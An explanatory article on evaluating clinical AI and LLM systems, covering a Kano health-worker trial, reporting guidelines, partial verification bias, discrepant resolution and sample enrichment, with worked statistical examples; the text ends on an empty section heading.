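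### Four checks on the same care plans

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested an LLM with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Such workers have three-year diplomas and are often the main providers of care in understaffed public clinics. Each worker interviewed a patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The LLM then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. The researchers therefore had two plans for every patient, one from before the LLM's advice and one from after.

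Neither plan affected the patient's treatment, since a physician at the clinic independently examined each patient, made a separate plan and provided the treatment. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After seeing the results, the physician graded the worker's two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced.

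The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. For the first few weeks, a software error meant that physicians always saw the unassisted plan first. The researchers therefore analysed physicians' grades only from the 491 later visits, about 450 of which had usable grades.

Three academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine read the notes of 59 patients, with two physicians grading each patient's plans. The researchers chose patients for whom the on-site physician had either rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or seen a large change, for better or worse, after the AI's advice, so the 59 were not a random sample.

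| Who or what checked the plans | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 642 | They reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| On-site physicians | 450 | Plans with an error went from 64% to 63%, no clear change |
| Laboratory tests | 354 to 575 per condition | Fewer needless malaria tests, more needless tests for the other two conditions, no clear change in missed cases |
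| Academic physicians | 59 | Plans with an error fell from 63% to 48% |

The health workers were enthusiastic and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients on the AI's advice. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because they had to fill in an explanation to report one. In a survey at the end, 56% agreed that the AI sometimes made errors.

According to the on-site physicians, the share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38.3%, and the share with missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41.1%. But the number of tests they considered unhelpful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

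The laboratory results are consistent with this. After the AI's advice, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. Testing everyone with symptoms found anaemia in about 11% of patients, a higher rate than the added tests found. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so it is a weak test of whether the AI would help workers detect malaria.

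Only the academic physicians found a large improvement. They found a 15.8-point drop in errors, while the on-site physicians had graded the same 59 patients and found a drop of 3.6 points, so the choice of patients doesn't fully explain the difference. The on-site estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of about 6. But the academics also judged the assisted plans less harmful, while the on-site physicians showed no clear preference.

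Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted workers to do more for them, and the academics expected greater benefits from this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study can't separate these explanations, so the academics may have been right. But it shows that reviewers who read only notes can approve of changes that the treating physician sees little value in.

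The 15.8-point improvement the academics found also may not hold for the other patients. In the group they graded, the on-site physicians had found errors in 93% of unassisted plans, compared with 64% overall.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to compare the AI's individual recommendations with the on-site physicians' plans. The AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. If the physician's plan is the reference standard, precision is about 53%, although some of the other suggestions may have been reasonable alternatives. The workers didn't filter out much of the poor advice, since only 58% of the changes they adopted brought their plans closer to the physician's.

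### What authors are expected to disclose

Readers can allow for these limits only if they know about them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that many journals now require authors to follow a reporting guideline. The main one for language models is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. On reviewers and selection, authors should report:

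- why they omitted any data, and how many participants each analysis included if they used patient records;
- the reviewers' qualifications and background, and the instructions they received;
- how many people labelled the data, what share of it more than one person labelled, and how well they agreed.

These items would expose many of the cuts described above, including the missing Chinese questions and the 55 disputed ratings. But no item specifically covers which part of each output the reviewers graded, so a study might satisfy the checklist without disclosing that they graded only three of eight recommendations. Researchers also don't have to explain how they found their reviewers. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, which readers can use to judge the risk of bias in studies of medical question answering, does cover reviewer selection. It recommends reviewers who suit the quality they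 are judging, so physicians should assess accuracy, while patients may be better judges of empathy.

STARD-AI, the guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, has 40 items. According to the checklist reproduced in *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol, 14 are new for AI, four are revised, and the rest come from the 2015 STARD guideline for medical tests. Under the 2015 guideline, researchers state whether they selected patients consecutively, at random or for convenience, and include a diagram showing how many dropped out at each stage. They also report whether the people who determined the right answer could see the test's result. For an AI system, readers can then see whether reviewers had already seen its recommendation when they decided what the patient needed.

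Authors don't always follow reporting checklists. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applies TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and finds that many described their datasets and data handling incompletely. In the review of diabetes materials, nine of the 24 studies either did not measure how well their reviewers agreed or did not report it. Tam and colleagues found that few studies published the checklists they had given reviewers, so it is hard to tell whether two studies that both report "accuracy" asked their reviewers to judge the same thing.

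## Why does checking only some outputs distort precision and recall?

Partial verification bias typically arises when reviewers read most of the flagged cases but only a few of the others, and the analysis treats the reviewed cases as representative of all cases. The estimated recall is then too high and the estimated specificity too low, although the estimated precision is usually accurate.

### A worked example

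Suppose a system screens 10,000 patients and flags 1,000, of whom 800 have a real problem. Of the 9,000 patients it does not flag, 200 also have a problem. Reviewers read all 1,000 flagged cases and a random 450 of the unflagged ones. They find 10 of the 200 missed cases, as expected from a one-in-20 sample.

| | Problem, all patients | No problem, all patients | Problem, reviewed | No problem, reviewed |
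|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 10 | 440 |

An analysis that uses only the 1,450 reviewed cases puts recall at 99% (800 out of 810) instead of the true 80% (800 out of 1,000). It puts specificity at 69% (440 out of 640) instead of 98% (8,800 out of 9,000). The system misses one problem in five and rarely flags a healthy patient, but this analysis makes it look as if it misses almost nothing and raises too many false alarms.

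Giving each reviewed unflagged case a weight of 20 corrects the distortion, because reviewers read only one in 20 of those cases. The 10 misses become 200, and the 440 true negatives become 8,800. The flagged cases keep a weight of one because reviewers read them all.

| | True value | Naive | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98% | 69% | 98% |
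| Accuracy | 96% | 86% | 96% |

The size of the error depends on how much the checking rates differ. Among all patients, the system caught four problems for every one it missed. Reviewers saw every catch but only a twentieth of the misses, so among reviewed patients the ratio is 20 times higher, at 80 to one. Under the same review, a system that caught only half of all problems would appear to have a recall of 95%.

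Reading fewer unflagged cases therefore raises the naive recall. If the reviewers had read 90 of them instead of 450, they would have found about two misses and reported a recall of 99.8%. If they had read none, they would have reported 100% for any system. The number of misses could then be between zero and 9,000, so the true recall could be between 8% and 100%, and only outside information could narrow that range.

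Doctors seldom order an invasive test to confirm a normal result, so patients with normal results tend to go unchecked. Unrecognised bias from this kind of selective checking was common in older research on medical tests. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias without the researchers noticing, and a later review that found it in 54% of 112 studies.

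### The general correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It needs four numbers. Let F be the number of flagged cases and U the number of unflagged cases, whether or not anyone reviewed them. Let p be the share of reviewed flagged cases that have a problem, and q the share of reviewed unflagged cases that have one. Then:

- recall = F × p ÷ (F × p + U × q)
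- specificity = U × (1 − q) ÷ (U × (1 − q) + F × (1 − p))

F × p estimates how many problems the system caught, and U × q estimates how many it missed. In the worked example, these are 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 and 9,000 × 10/450 = 200.

The formulas also work when reviewers check only some of the flagged cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, recall is 91% and specificity is 58%. After correcting for the people who had no biopsy, recall is 57% and specificity is 91%.

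A second method, inverse-probability weighting, gives each reviewed case a weight of one divided by its chance of being reviewed. To estimate recall, the analyst adds up the weights of the reviewed cases that had a problem and were flagged, then divides by the total weight of all reviewed cases that had a problem. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson set out the underlying idea for surveys in 1952. When the chance of review depends only on whether the system flagged the case, both methods give the same answer.

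Case-by-case weighting is more convenient when the chance of review also depends on things like the patient's age or number of medicines. In a planned audit, the people drawing the sample set these chances and can record them. With data from ordinary care, an analyst has to estimate them from the records, usually with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, counts 48 methods that correct for verification bias or fill in the missing results.

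Estimating recall requires the number of unflagged cases as well as the share of them with a problem, and it's easy to mistake a low share for high recall. In the worked example, only 2.2% of unflagged patients have a problem, but the system misses a fifth of all problems because the unflagged group is so large.

The same caution applies to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), in which one model answered questions about heart-disease guidelines and a second model, the checker, compared each claim with the guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 claims that the checker rejected and found that 284 were true hallucinations. To look for errors the checker had missed, a hospital physician read 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. An estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were errors (95%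 confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

If the checker accepted ten claims for every one it rejected, even a 3.2% error rate among 6,060 accepted claims would mean about 194 missed errors and a recall of 59%. Across the error rate's confidence interval, recall would range from 41% to 87%.

### How much difference weighting makes

In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) used simulations to measure the bias. They studied algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition, but the arithmetic is the same for a system that flags patients for a change in treatment. In each simulated cohort of 3,000 patients, they knew who had the condition. The simulated review covered every flagged patient and a random 150, 275 or 400 of the others. They ran 162 scenarios 2,000 times each,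 varying how common the condition was (5%, 10% or 20%), how well the algorithm performed and how its misses were distributed.

| | Average error, naive | Average error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.129 | +0.005 |
| Specificity | −0.381 | almost zero |
| Accuracy | −0.216 | almost zero |
| Negative predictive value | −0.002 | almost zero |
| Precision | none | none |

On average, the naive analysis overstated recall by about 13 percentage points and understated specificity by 38. Weighting removed nearly all of this error. A small error remains in recall because recall is a ratio whose denominator includes an estimated number of misses, but this error shrinks as the sample grows. The 95% confidence intervals for the weighted figures contained the true values 94.1% to 96.1% of the time.

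Tang and colleagues also used real records from Duke University's health system, where reviewers had read the charts of all 3,336 patients in a breast cancer cohort. Of the 2,503 patients with enough follow-up to assess recurrence within three years, 108 had a recurrence. The algorithm's true recall was 63%. The researchers then simulated a review of only the flagged charts and 125 of the others, repeating the draw 500 times. The weighted estimates of recall averaged 65.5%. By the worked example's arithmetic, a naive analysis of the same charts would have given about 97%.

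But a correct average does not make any one study precise. The middle 95% of those 500 weighted estimates ran from 45% to 87%. A draw of 125 charts contains only about two of the 40 missed recurrences, so finding one more or one fewer changes the result a lot. (Tang and colleagues also provide a method for deciding in advance how many charts to read.)

### When reviewers find only a few misses

Cronin and Vickers show how unstable corrected recall can be by changing the number of missed cancers in their example while keeping the number of biopsies at 40. Corrected recall is 57% with five misses, 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. A different result for one patient out of 500 can therefore change corrected recall by ten points or more.

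They found the same problem in published work. One study tested self-collected swabs for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, in 435 women. Of these, 122 had a colposcopy, the examination used as the reference standard. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because it found no misses, but one miss would have reduced that to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 misses, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its corrected recall of 65% by only three points.

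The worked example has 10 misses, which is enough for a usable but rough estimate. The formula of Tang and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 88% for its recall of 80%. Treating the sample as complete hides misses and understates the uncertainty, giving a naive interval of 98% to 99% that doesn't contain the true recall.

Weighting can't help when reviewers find no misses, because zero times any weight is still zero. In the NHS medication study, Normand and colleagues reweighted their results by the share of the wider population that the system flagged. Among the randomly chosen patients who had met none of the rules for risky prescribing, the system left 44 unflagged, and the clinician found no problem in any of them. With only 44 patients, up to about 8% of such unflagged patients could still have a problem. Reporting an exact upper limit on the number of misses is therefore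 more informative than reporting only a recall of 100%. If the reviewers in the worked example had read 450 unflagged cases and found no misses, as many as 71 could remain, and recall could be as low as 92%.

### When selection depends on something unrecorded

Both corrections assume that a case's chance of review depends only on recorded data, such as the system's flag or the patient's age. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It means that among cases with the same recorded data, those with a problem are as likely to be reviewed as those without.

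A random draw makes this assumption true by design. It fails if clinicians choose unflagged cases to read because something seems worrying and nobody records what it was. Suppose patients with a missed problem were twice as likely as other unflagged patients to be among the 450 in the worked example. Reviewers would find about 20 misses instead of 10, and the weighted recall estimate would fall to 67%. If those patients were half as likely to be chosen, the estimate would rise to 89%. True recall is 80% in both cases, but the reviewed data would not reveal the error.

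A random sample can also become biased after it is drawn. If reviewers replace records that are too long to read with shorter ones, they probably lose some of the cases with the most hidden problems. The sample size stays at 450, so readers can't detect the swap from the final count.

Tang and colleagues tested a mild failure of this kind. Among patients with similar predicted risk, they made the odds of review 1.2 times as high for those who had the condition as for those who didn't. The estimated recall was too low, and its confidence intervals excluded the true value more often.

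The choice of assumption can matter as much as the decision to correct at all. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them also had angiography, an invasive X-ray of the arteries that served as the reference standard. Doctors sent 30% of patients with an abnormal scan for angiography, but only 3.5% of those with a normal one.

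| Analysis | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 97.5% | 14.4% | 45.7% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% | 45.7% |
| Begg and Greenes, allowing for age | 84.0% | 59.1% | 44.4% |
| Selection may depend on the disease itself | 71.2% | 64.4% | 65.5% |

The last row uses a method that lets the chance of angiography depend on whether the patient really had the disease, which could happen if doctors noticed symptoms that aren't in the data. It lowers recall by another ten points and raises precision by 20. We can't tell from the data which row is right, because that depends on how many of the 2,217 patients who never had angiography had the disease. An analyst who doubts the assumption can at least report how much recall changes across a range of selection ratios, as in the "twice as likely" and "half as likely" calculations above.

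Weighting also assumes that every verdict is correct, which is questionable if reviewers examine some cases more carefully than others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a study will overstate both recall and specificity if it uses a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones. An AI review would have the same problem if reviewers studied the full record of each flagged patient but only skimmed the records of the others. If skimming caught only half of the misses in the worked example, the weighted recall would be 89%, even with a random sample.

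### Rechecking only the disagreements

Some studies compare the system's answers with an existing set of labels, then ask an expert to recheck only the cases where the two differ. If the researchers then correct the labels and recalculate the scores, the scores can only rise or stay the same, because no one has rechecked the cases where the two agree.

Suppose an expert reviews only the cases where the system and the label disagree. If the system flagged a case and the label showed no problem, the case starts as a false positive, and the expert can leave it or change it to a true positive. If the system did not flag a case and the label showed a problem, the case starts as a false negative, and the expert can leave it or change it to a true negative. Cases where the system and the label made the same mistake already count as right, and the expert never sees them. Precision, recall, specificity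 and accuracy can therefore only rise or stay the same, because every change turns a "wrong" case into a "right" one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, calls this practice "discrepant resolution". Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends against using the altered results to estimate a test's performance. The guidance isn't binding, and the agency wrote it for diagnostic tests with a yes-or-no result, but the argument applies equally to AI recommendations.

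In the FDA's example, 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one. The two tests agree on 211 people and disagree on nine. A reference standard then shows that the new test was right for eight of the nine. The example also gives everyone's true condition, which a real study of this kind would not have.

| New test | Against the older test | After rechecking nine disagreements | Against the truth |
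|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88.9% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Recall | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Checking only some outputs distorts recall most. The two tests had missed the same six people, so rechecking only the disagreements raised the apparent recall to 97.8% when the true figure was 86.3%. The FDA points out that even replacing the expert with a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. With nine disagreements, coin flips would favour the new test in four or five, raising its apparent accuracy from 95.9% to about 98%.

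The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate recall and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect reference standard. Researchers must also check some of the cases where the two tests agree. One design the FDA accepts applies the reference standard to every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusts for the different checking rates. In the example, checking a random third of the 171 people whom both tests called negative would find, on average, two of the six cases that both tests missed, and each would count as three.

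*RadOnc-GPT* (2025) describes a language-model agent that labels what happened to patients after radiotherapy, such as whether their cancer returned. The agent disagreed with the existing labels in 48 of 395 cases. Experts reviewed all 48 and found that the existing label was wrong in 30 and the agent was wrong in 13. They could not settle the other five. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the unsettled cases, precision rose from 74.3% to 90.3% and recall from 92.6% to 97.0%.

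Much of that improvement may be real, since the original labels were clearly poor. But the labels were wrong in 30 of the 48 disagreements, so they were probably wrong in some of the 347 agreements too. If the model and the labels had both missed the same ten patients, recall would be about 90% instead of 97%. Checking a random sample of the agreements would have shown whether such cases existed.

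### Sending experts only the suspected errors

Experts can also review only the answers that an automatic grader has marked wrong. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked language models factual questions about the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. One question was whether the patient had received treatment before surgery. The automatic grader accepted an answer if it contained the expected option and none of the wrong ones.

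The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave 1,664 answers, and the grader marked 78 wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 without seeing the expected answers. Fifteen were correct after all, another 15 had errors of no clinical importance, and 48 had errors that could have affected a patient's care. Saukkoriipi and colleagues conclude that 2.9% of all answers contained a clinically significant error.

The 48 errors are well supported, but the 2.9% error rate is best read as a minimum because the main review did not cover the 1,586 answers that the grader had accepted. If 1% of those contained a significant error, there would be 16 more errors and the rate would be 3.8%. If the oncologist had read a random 150 of the accepted answers and found nothing wrong, the study could have put an upper limit of about 5% on the overall rate.

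A wrong answer could pass the grader if the expected answer was wrong in the same way. The same oncologist wrote the expected answers, then wrote them again two months later without seeing the first set. The two sets matched for 1,685 of 1,927 questions (87.4%), and the researchers dropped the rest. This will have removed many careless mistakes, but not a misreading that the oncologist made both times. The dropped questions were probably harder than average, so the model might have done worse on the full set.

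A second check covered some of the accepted answers. The researchers had asked every question in two wordings, and the oncologist reviewed 38 pairs in which the grader had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Three pairs were not real conflicts. Of the other 35, 16 contained a clinically significant error and 19 a minor one. Rewording a question can therefore produce a clinically significant error, but this check can't reveal errors that the model made under both wordings, which are the ones a grader with a faulty expected answer would accept.

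Saukkoriipi and colleagues avoided the mistake the FDA warns about. They kept the model's original accuracy of 95.3% as the main result and reported the expert's findings separately. Counting the 15 rescued answers as correct would have raised accuracy to 96.2%.

Reviewing suspected errors can be worth the time because it can show how serious the known errors are, give developers examples to fix, and establish a minimum number of errors. According to the FDA, checking disagreements between two methods against a reference standard can also show which method is right more often when they differ, but not how much more often it is right in the whole population.

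Reviewing selected cases is also a good way to find mistakes in the labels themselves. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes correcting labels in MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems. Physicians worked out the answers to 50 problems that an earlier stage had picked out for manual review, and the project produced new labels for 887 problems in total. Models scored lower against the original labels than against the new ones, which the paper attributes to errors in the originals. More accurate labels are useful for every later test, but someone still has to check a random sample of the labels that nobody had questioned to know how accurate the full set is.

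### When precision is safe

Partial verification bias does not affect precision in the worked example because precision depends only on flagged cases, and reviewers read all of those. Reading a random sample of the flagged cases would also give the right precision on average, but with a wider confidence interval. Negative predictive value depends only on unflagged cases, so it is also unbiased if the unflagged cases reviewed are a random sample.

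Precision becomes unreliable when something besides the flag affects which flagged cases get reviewed. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes this distinction for medical tests, where doctors often use other information about the patient, as well as the test result, to decide whom to investigate further. In an AI review, the other influence could be the system's confidence. Suppose reviewers read only the 500 flagged cases with the highest confidence scores and find 470 real problems. They would report a precision of 94%, although the other 500 flagged cases contain only 330 real problems and the true figure is 80%. Recall would be wrong too, because the Begg and Greenes formula would use 940 catches instead of the actual 800, giving 82%. Weighting could correct both figures if the review recorded the confidence scores and included some low-scoring cases, but not if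 those cases had no chance of selection.

Even a correct precision figure applies only to the mix of patients reviewed. If the review deliberately includes a larger share of difficult or risky cases than ordinary practice does, the figure will differ from the precision there.

A precision estimate also depends on reviewers being willing to reject a flag. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in notes written by three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. Language models found and verified 618 errors, and two clinicians checked 33 of them. One upheld 20 out of 21 and the other 12 out of 12, which suggests high precision. But the researchers had also slipped in 13 supposed errors that the verification step had rejected, and the clinicians upheld all 13. The verification step may have discarded real errors. Or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they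 were shown, in which case their approval of the other 32 is weak evidence that those were real.

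## What happens to the results when difficult cases are chosen on purpose?

Researchers often review an enriched sample, which deliberately contains a higher proportion of difficult, risky or positive cases than the population, because a random sample may contain too few problems to study. If 2% of patients have a dangerous prescription, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them, and each one the system misses will lower its recall by about 17 percentage points. A sample with 100 such patients gives a much steadier estimate of recall and more mistakes to examine. But the raw percentages describe the enriched sample, and some can be far from what a clinic would see.

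### How enrichment changes each figure

Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose a system has recall and specificity of 90% each, and 5% of patients have a problem. Among 1,000 patients, it catches 45 of the 50 problems and raises 95 false alarms, for a precision of 32%. If researchers instead assemble 500 patients with a problem and 500 without, the same system catches 450 problems and raises 50 false alarms, for a precision of 90%. The system is no better, but the sample contains fewer patients without a problem who could set off a false alarm.

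Recall and specificity stay the same in this example because recall depends only on patients with a problem and specificity only on patients without one. This holds only if the chosen patients are otherwise typical. A system has more opportunities for a false alarm with a patient on 15 medicines than with a patient on two, so a sample of complicated patients tends to lower specificity. The effect on recall is harder to predict, because a problem can be harder to find in a long record, but a patient with several problems gives the system several reasons to raise a flag.

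| Extra cases in the sample | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patients with a problem | Too high | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Complicated patients | Either way | Either way | Usually too low |
| Patients the system flagged | Unchanged | Too high | Too low |
| Patients the system got wrong | Too low | Too low | Too low |

Researchers can avoid the distortions in the last two rows by choosing cases without looking at the system's answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) describes an example from a check of an LLM judge that looked for overconfident medical answers. Three physicians graded some of the answers the judge had graded. The first two review sets, of 120 and 90 answers, were chosen using the judge's own labels and contained too few unsafe answers to estimate its recall.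 Afrasyab therefore added 72 answers that were likely to include more unsafe ones, chosen by question type and the instructions given to the model.

The judge's verdict did not affect that choice, so an unsafe answer it had missed could enter the set as easily as one it had caught. Measured against the physicians' grades, the judge's recall was 100% and its specificity was 55%. However, some of the instructions required the model to commit to a definite answer, which may have made its errors unusually obvious. If so, the judge's recall could be lower for subtler errors.

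### How the NHS study chose its 300 patients

Normand and colleagues wanted patients complicated enough to expose the system's failures, but also some basis for estimating how it would perform in ordinary practice. They drew three groups of 100 from a test set of 200,000 patients:

- The first group had met at least one of ten prescribing-safety indicators, which are rules for spotting risky prescriptions, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. In the full test set, 8,326 patients had met at least one, and the researchers spread their selection across all ten.
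- The second group had met none of the indicators but resembled the first in age, sex, number of current prescriptions and recent contact with their general practice.
- The third group had also met none of the indicators. The researchers ran the system on a larger set of such patients, then randomly chose 50 it had flagged and 50 it had not.

A random sample of 300 patients would have included only about 12 who met an indicator. One clinician reviewed all the cases, partly because only clinicians who already had access to the data could take part. The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients analysed (74.4%).

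### Why recall was 100% but most outputs contained an error

The system had 100% recall and 83.1% specificity, but only 46.9% of its outputs were fully correct. Recall and specificity measure only whether the system flagged the right patients, and the share of outputs counted as correct falls when more has to be right in each one.

| What had to be right | Patients | Share of 277 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient needed action | 265 | 95.7% |
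| That, and the full list of issues | 180 | 65.0% |
| That, the list and the proposed intervention | 130 | 46.9% |

The 59 patients whom the system rightly left unflagged count as correct in every row because there was nothing more to get right. All the losses after the first row come from the 206 patients with a problem. The output was fully correct for only 71 of them (34.5%). For another 46, the system listed the issues correctly but proposed an intervention that was only partly correct. Counting those outputs as correct would raise the overall share from 46.9% to 63.5%.

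Scoring by patient also hides omissions. An automated scorer put the same model's recall for individual issues at 57%. The clinician could see the output while grading, which probably made all these results look somewhat better.

Enrichment also affects the share of outputs that were fully correct (46.9%). About three-quarters of the sampled patients had a problem, and the system has to get more right for those patients. In a practice where fewer patients have a problem, a larger share of outputs would be fully correct, even if the system handled each type of patient no better than it did in the sample.

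### Estimating the results for ordinary patients

Only the third group can show how the system performs on ordinary patients. After exclusions it had 95 patients, and the system had flagged 51 of them. (The plan was to select 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients, and the paper doesn't explain the extra flagged one.) The clinician confirmed a problem in 46 of the 51 flagged patients and found none in the 44 unflagged patients.

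The sample was split roughly in half between flagged and unflagged patients, but the system flagged 46.3% of all patients who met none of the indicators. Normand and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each half by its true share. Out of every 1,000 such patients, the system would flag 463. At the rate of 46 in 51, about 418 of those would have a real problem and 45 would be false alarms. The other 537 would be unflagged, with no known misses.

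The table compares their estimates with the raw results. Its first two columns of figures split the 277 patients into the two deliberately complicated groups and the third group.

| | Two complicated groups (182) | Third group (95) | All patients, raw (277) | Third group, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a problem | 87.9% | 48.4% | 74.4% | 41.5% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
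| Specificity | 68.2% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 92.3% |
| Precision | 95.8% | 90.2% | 94.5% | 90.2% |

Specificity varies most. The system raised false alarms for seven of the 22 complicated patients who had no problem, but for five of the 49 in the third group. With 22 patients, the 68.2% specificity is very uncertain, but the difference is what one would expect if long medication lists give the system more to flag. The raw specificity of 83.1% combines both groups, so it depends on how many patients the researchers took from each.

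Precision falls from 94.5% to 90.2% among ordinary patients because problems are less common in that group. The fall is small because the clinician judged that about four in ten of these patients still had a problem. If only 5% actually had one, a system with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of about 41%.

Normand and colleagues don't give a reweighted figure for fully correct outputs, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. If the system gave fully correct outputs for 34.5% of the 418 patients with a problem, that would be 144 patients. Adding the 537 it correctly left unflagged gives 681 out of 1,000, or 68%, compared with 46.9% in the raw sample.

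This estimate assumes that the system handles problems equally well in ordinary and complicated patients, but it may do better with ordinary ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system's average score from the clinician's grading was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Some of that difference could reflect how often patients in each group had a problem, because the system gets full marks for correctly leaving a patient unflagged.

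The reweighted estimate also excludes the patients with the clearest signs of risky prescribing, the roughly 4% of the test set who had met a prescribing-safety indicator. The clinician found a problem in 71 of the 73 such patients in the indicator analysis, so including them would raise the share of patients with a problem, but only by about two percentage points.

Some of them were excluded by mistake. Normand and colleagues later found errors in how they had programmed two of the ten indicators. The other eight had picked out 3,984 patients, so the two faulty ones alone had kept about 4,300 patients out of the third group.

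### What 44 patients without a miss can rule out

The reweighted recall is still 100%, but finding no misses among 44 patients is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 8%. At 8%, there would be 43 misses among the 537 unflagged patients, and recall would be 418 out of 461, or about 91%.

In the full test set, roughly 103,000 patients met none of the indicators and would not be flagged. A miss rate of 8% would leave about 8,300 of them with an undetected problem. If the clinician had found one miss among the 44, the estimated recall would have been 97%.

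The published confidence interval for recall, 98.2% to 100%, was calculated as if the 206 patients with a problem were a simple random sample, but 160 of them came from the two complicated groups. The result is good evidence that the system flags complicated patients, at least by this clinician's judgement, but much weaker evidence that it would flag an ordinary patient with a single problem that is easy to overlook.

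### What unequal weights cost

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that reweighting can remove the bias from enrichment when researchers set each case's chance of selection themselves. But reweighting usually makes the results less certain, because a few cases with large weights can dominate the results.

A common way to measure this loss is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) describes as the number of units that effectively contribute to a weighted sample. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

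- effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of cases. The more they differ, the smaller it gets.

In the NHS study, for example, the researchers reviewed similar numbers of patients for each indicator, although some indicators were far more common than others. In the test set, 2,279 patients had taken a beta-blocker despite having asthma. Ten of them were in the analysis, so each represents about 228 patients. Only 17 patients had heart failure and took diltiazem or verapamil, heart drugs that can worsen heart failure. Six of them were in the analysis, so each represents about three.

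The clinician agreed with the indicator in 51 of the 73 cases, or 69.9%. Weighting each indicator by its number of patients lowers this to about 63%, mainly because the clinician agreed in only six of the ten asthma cases. The effective sample size is 27, so the weighted figure is about as uncertain as one from 27 randomly chosen patients, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points instead of 11.

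Kish's formula is only a guide. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting samples, explains that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the results. Here they are related, since agreement ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the indicator. The loss also differs between measures. Precision uses only flagged cases, so if those all have the same weight, there is no loss for precision, whatever the weights of the unflagged cases.

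Mild enrichment reduces the effective sample size only slightly. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025) used chart reviews to test ways of filling gaps in health records. The researchers made sure that half of the reviewed patients had been to hospital or an emergency department in the past two years, compared with 32% of the whole sample. By Kish's formula, 100 charts chosen this way are equivalent to about 89 chosen at random.

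### When 72 cases count as 15

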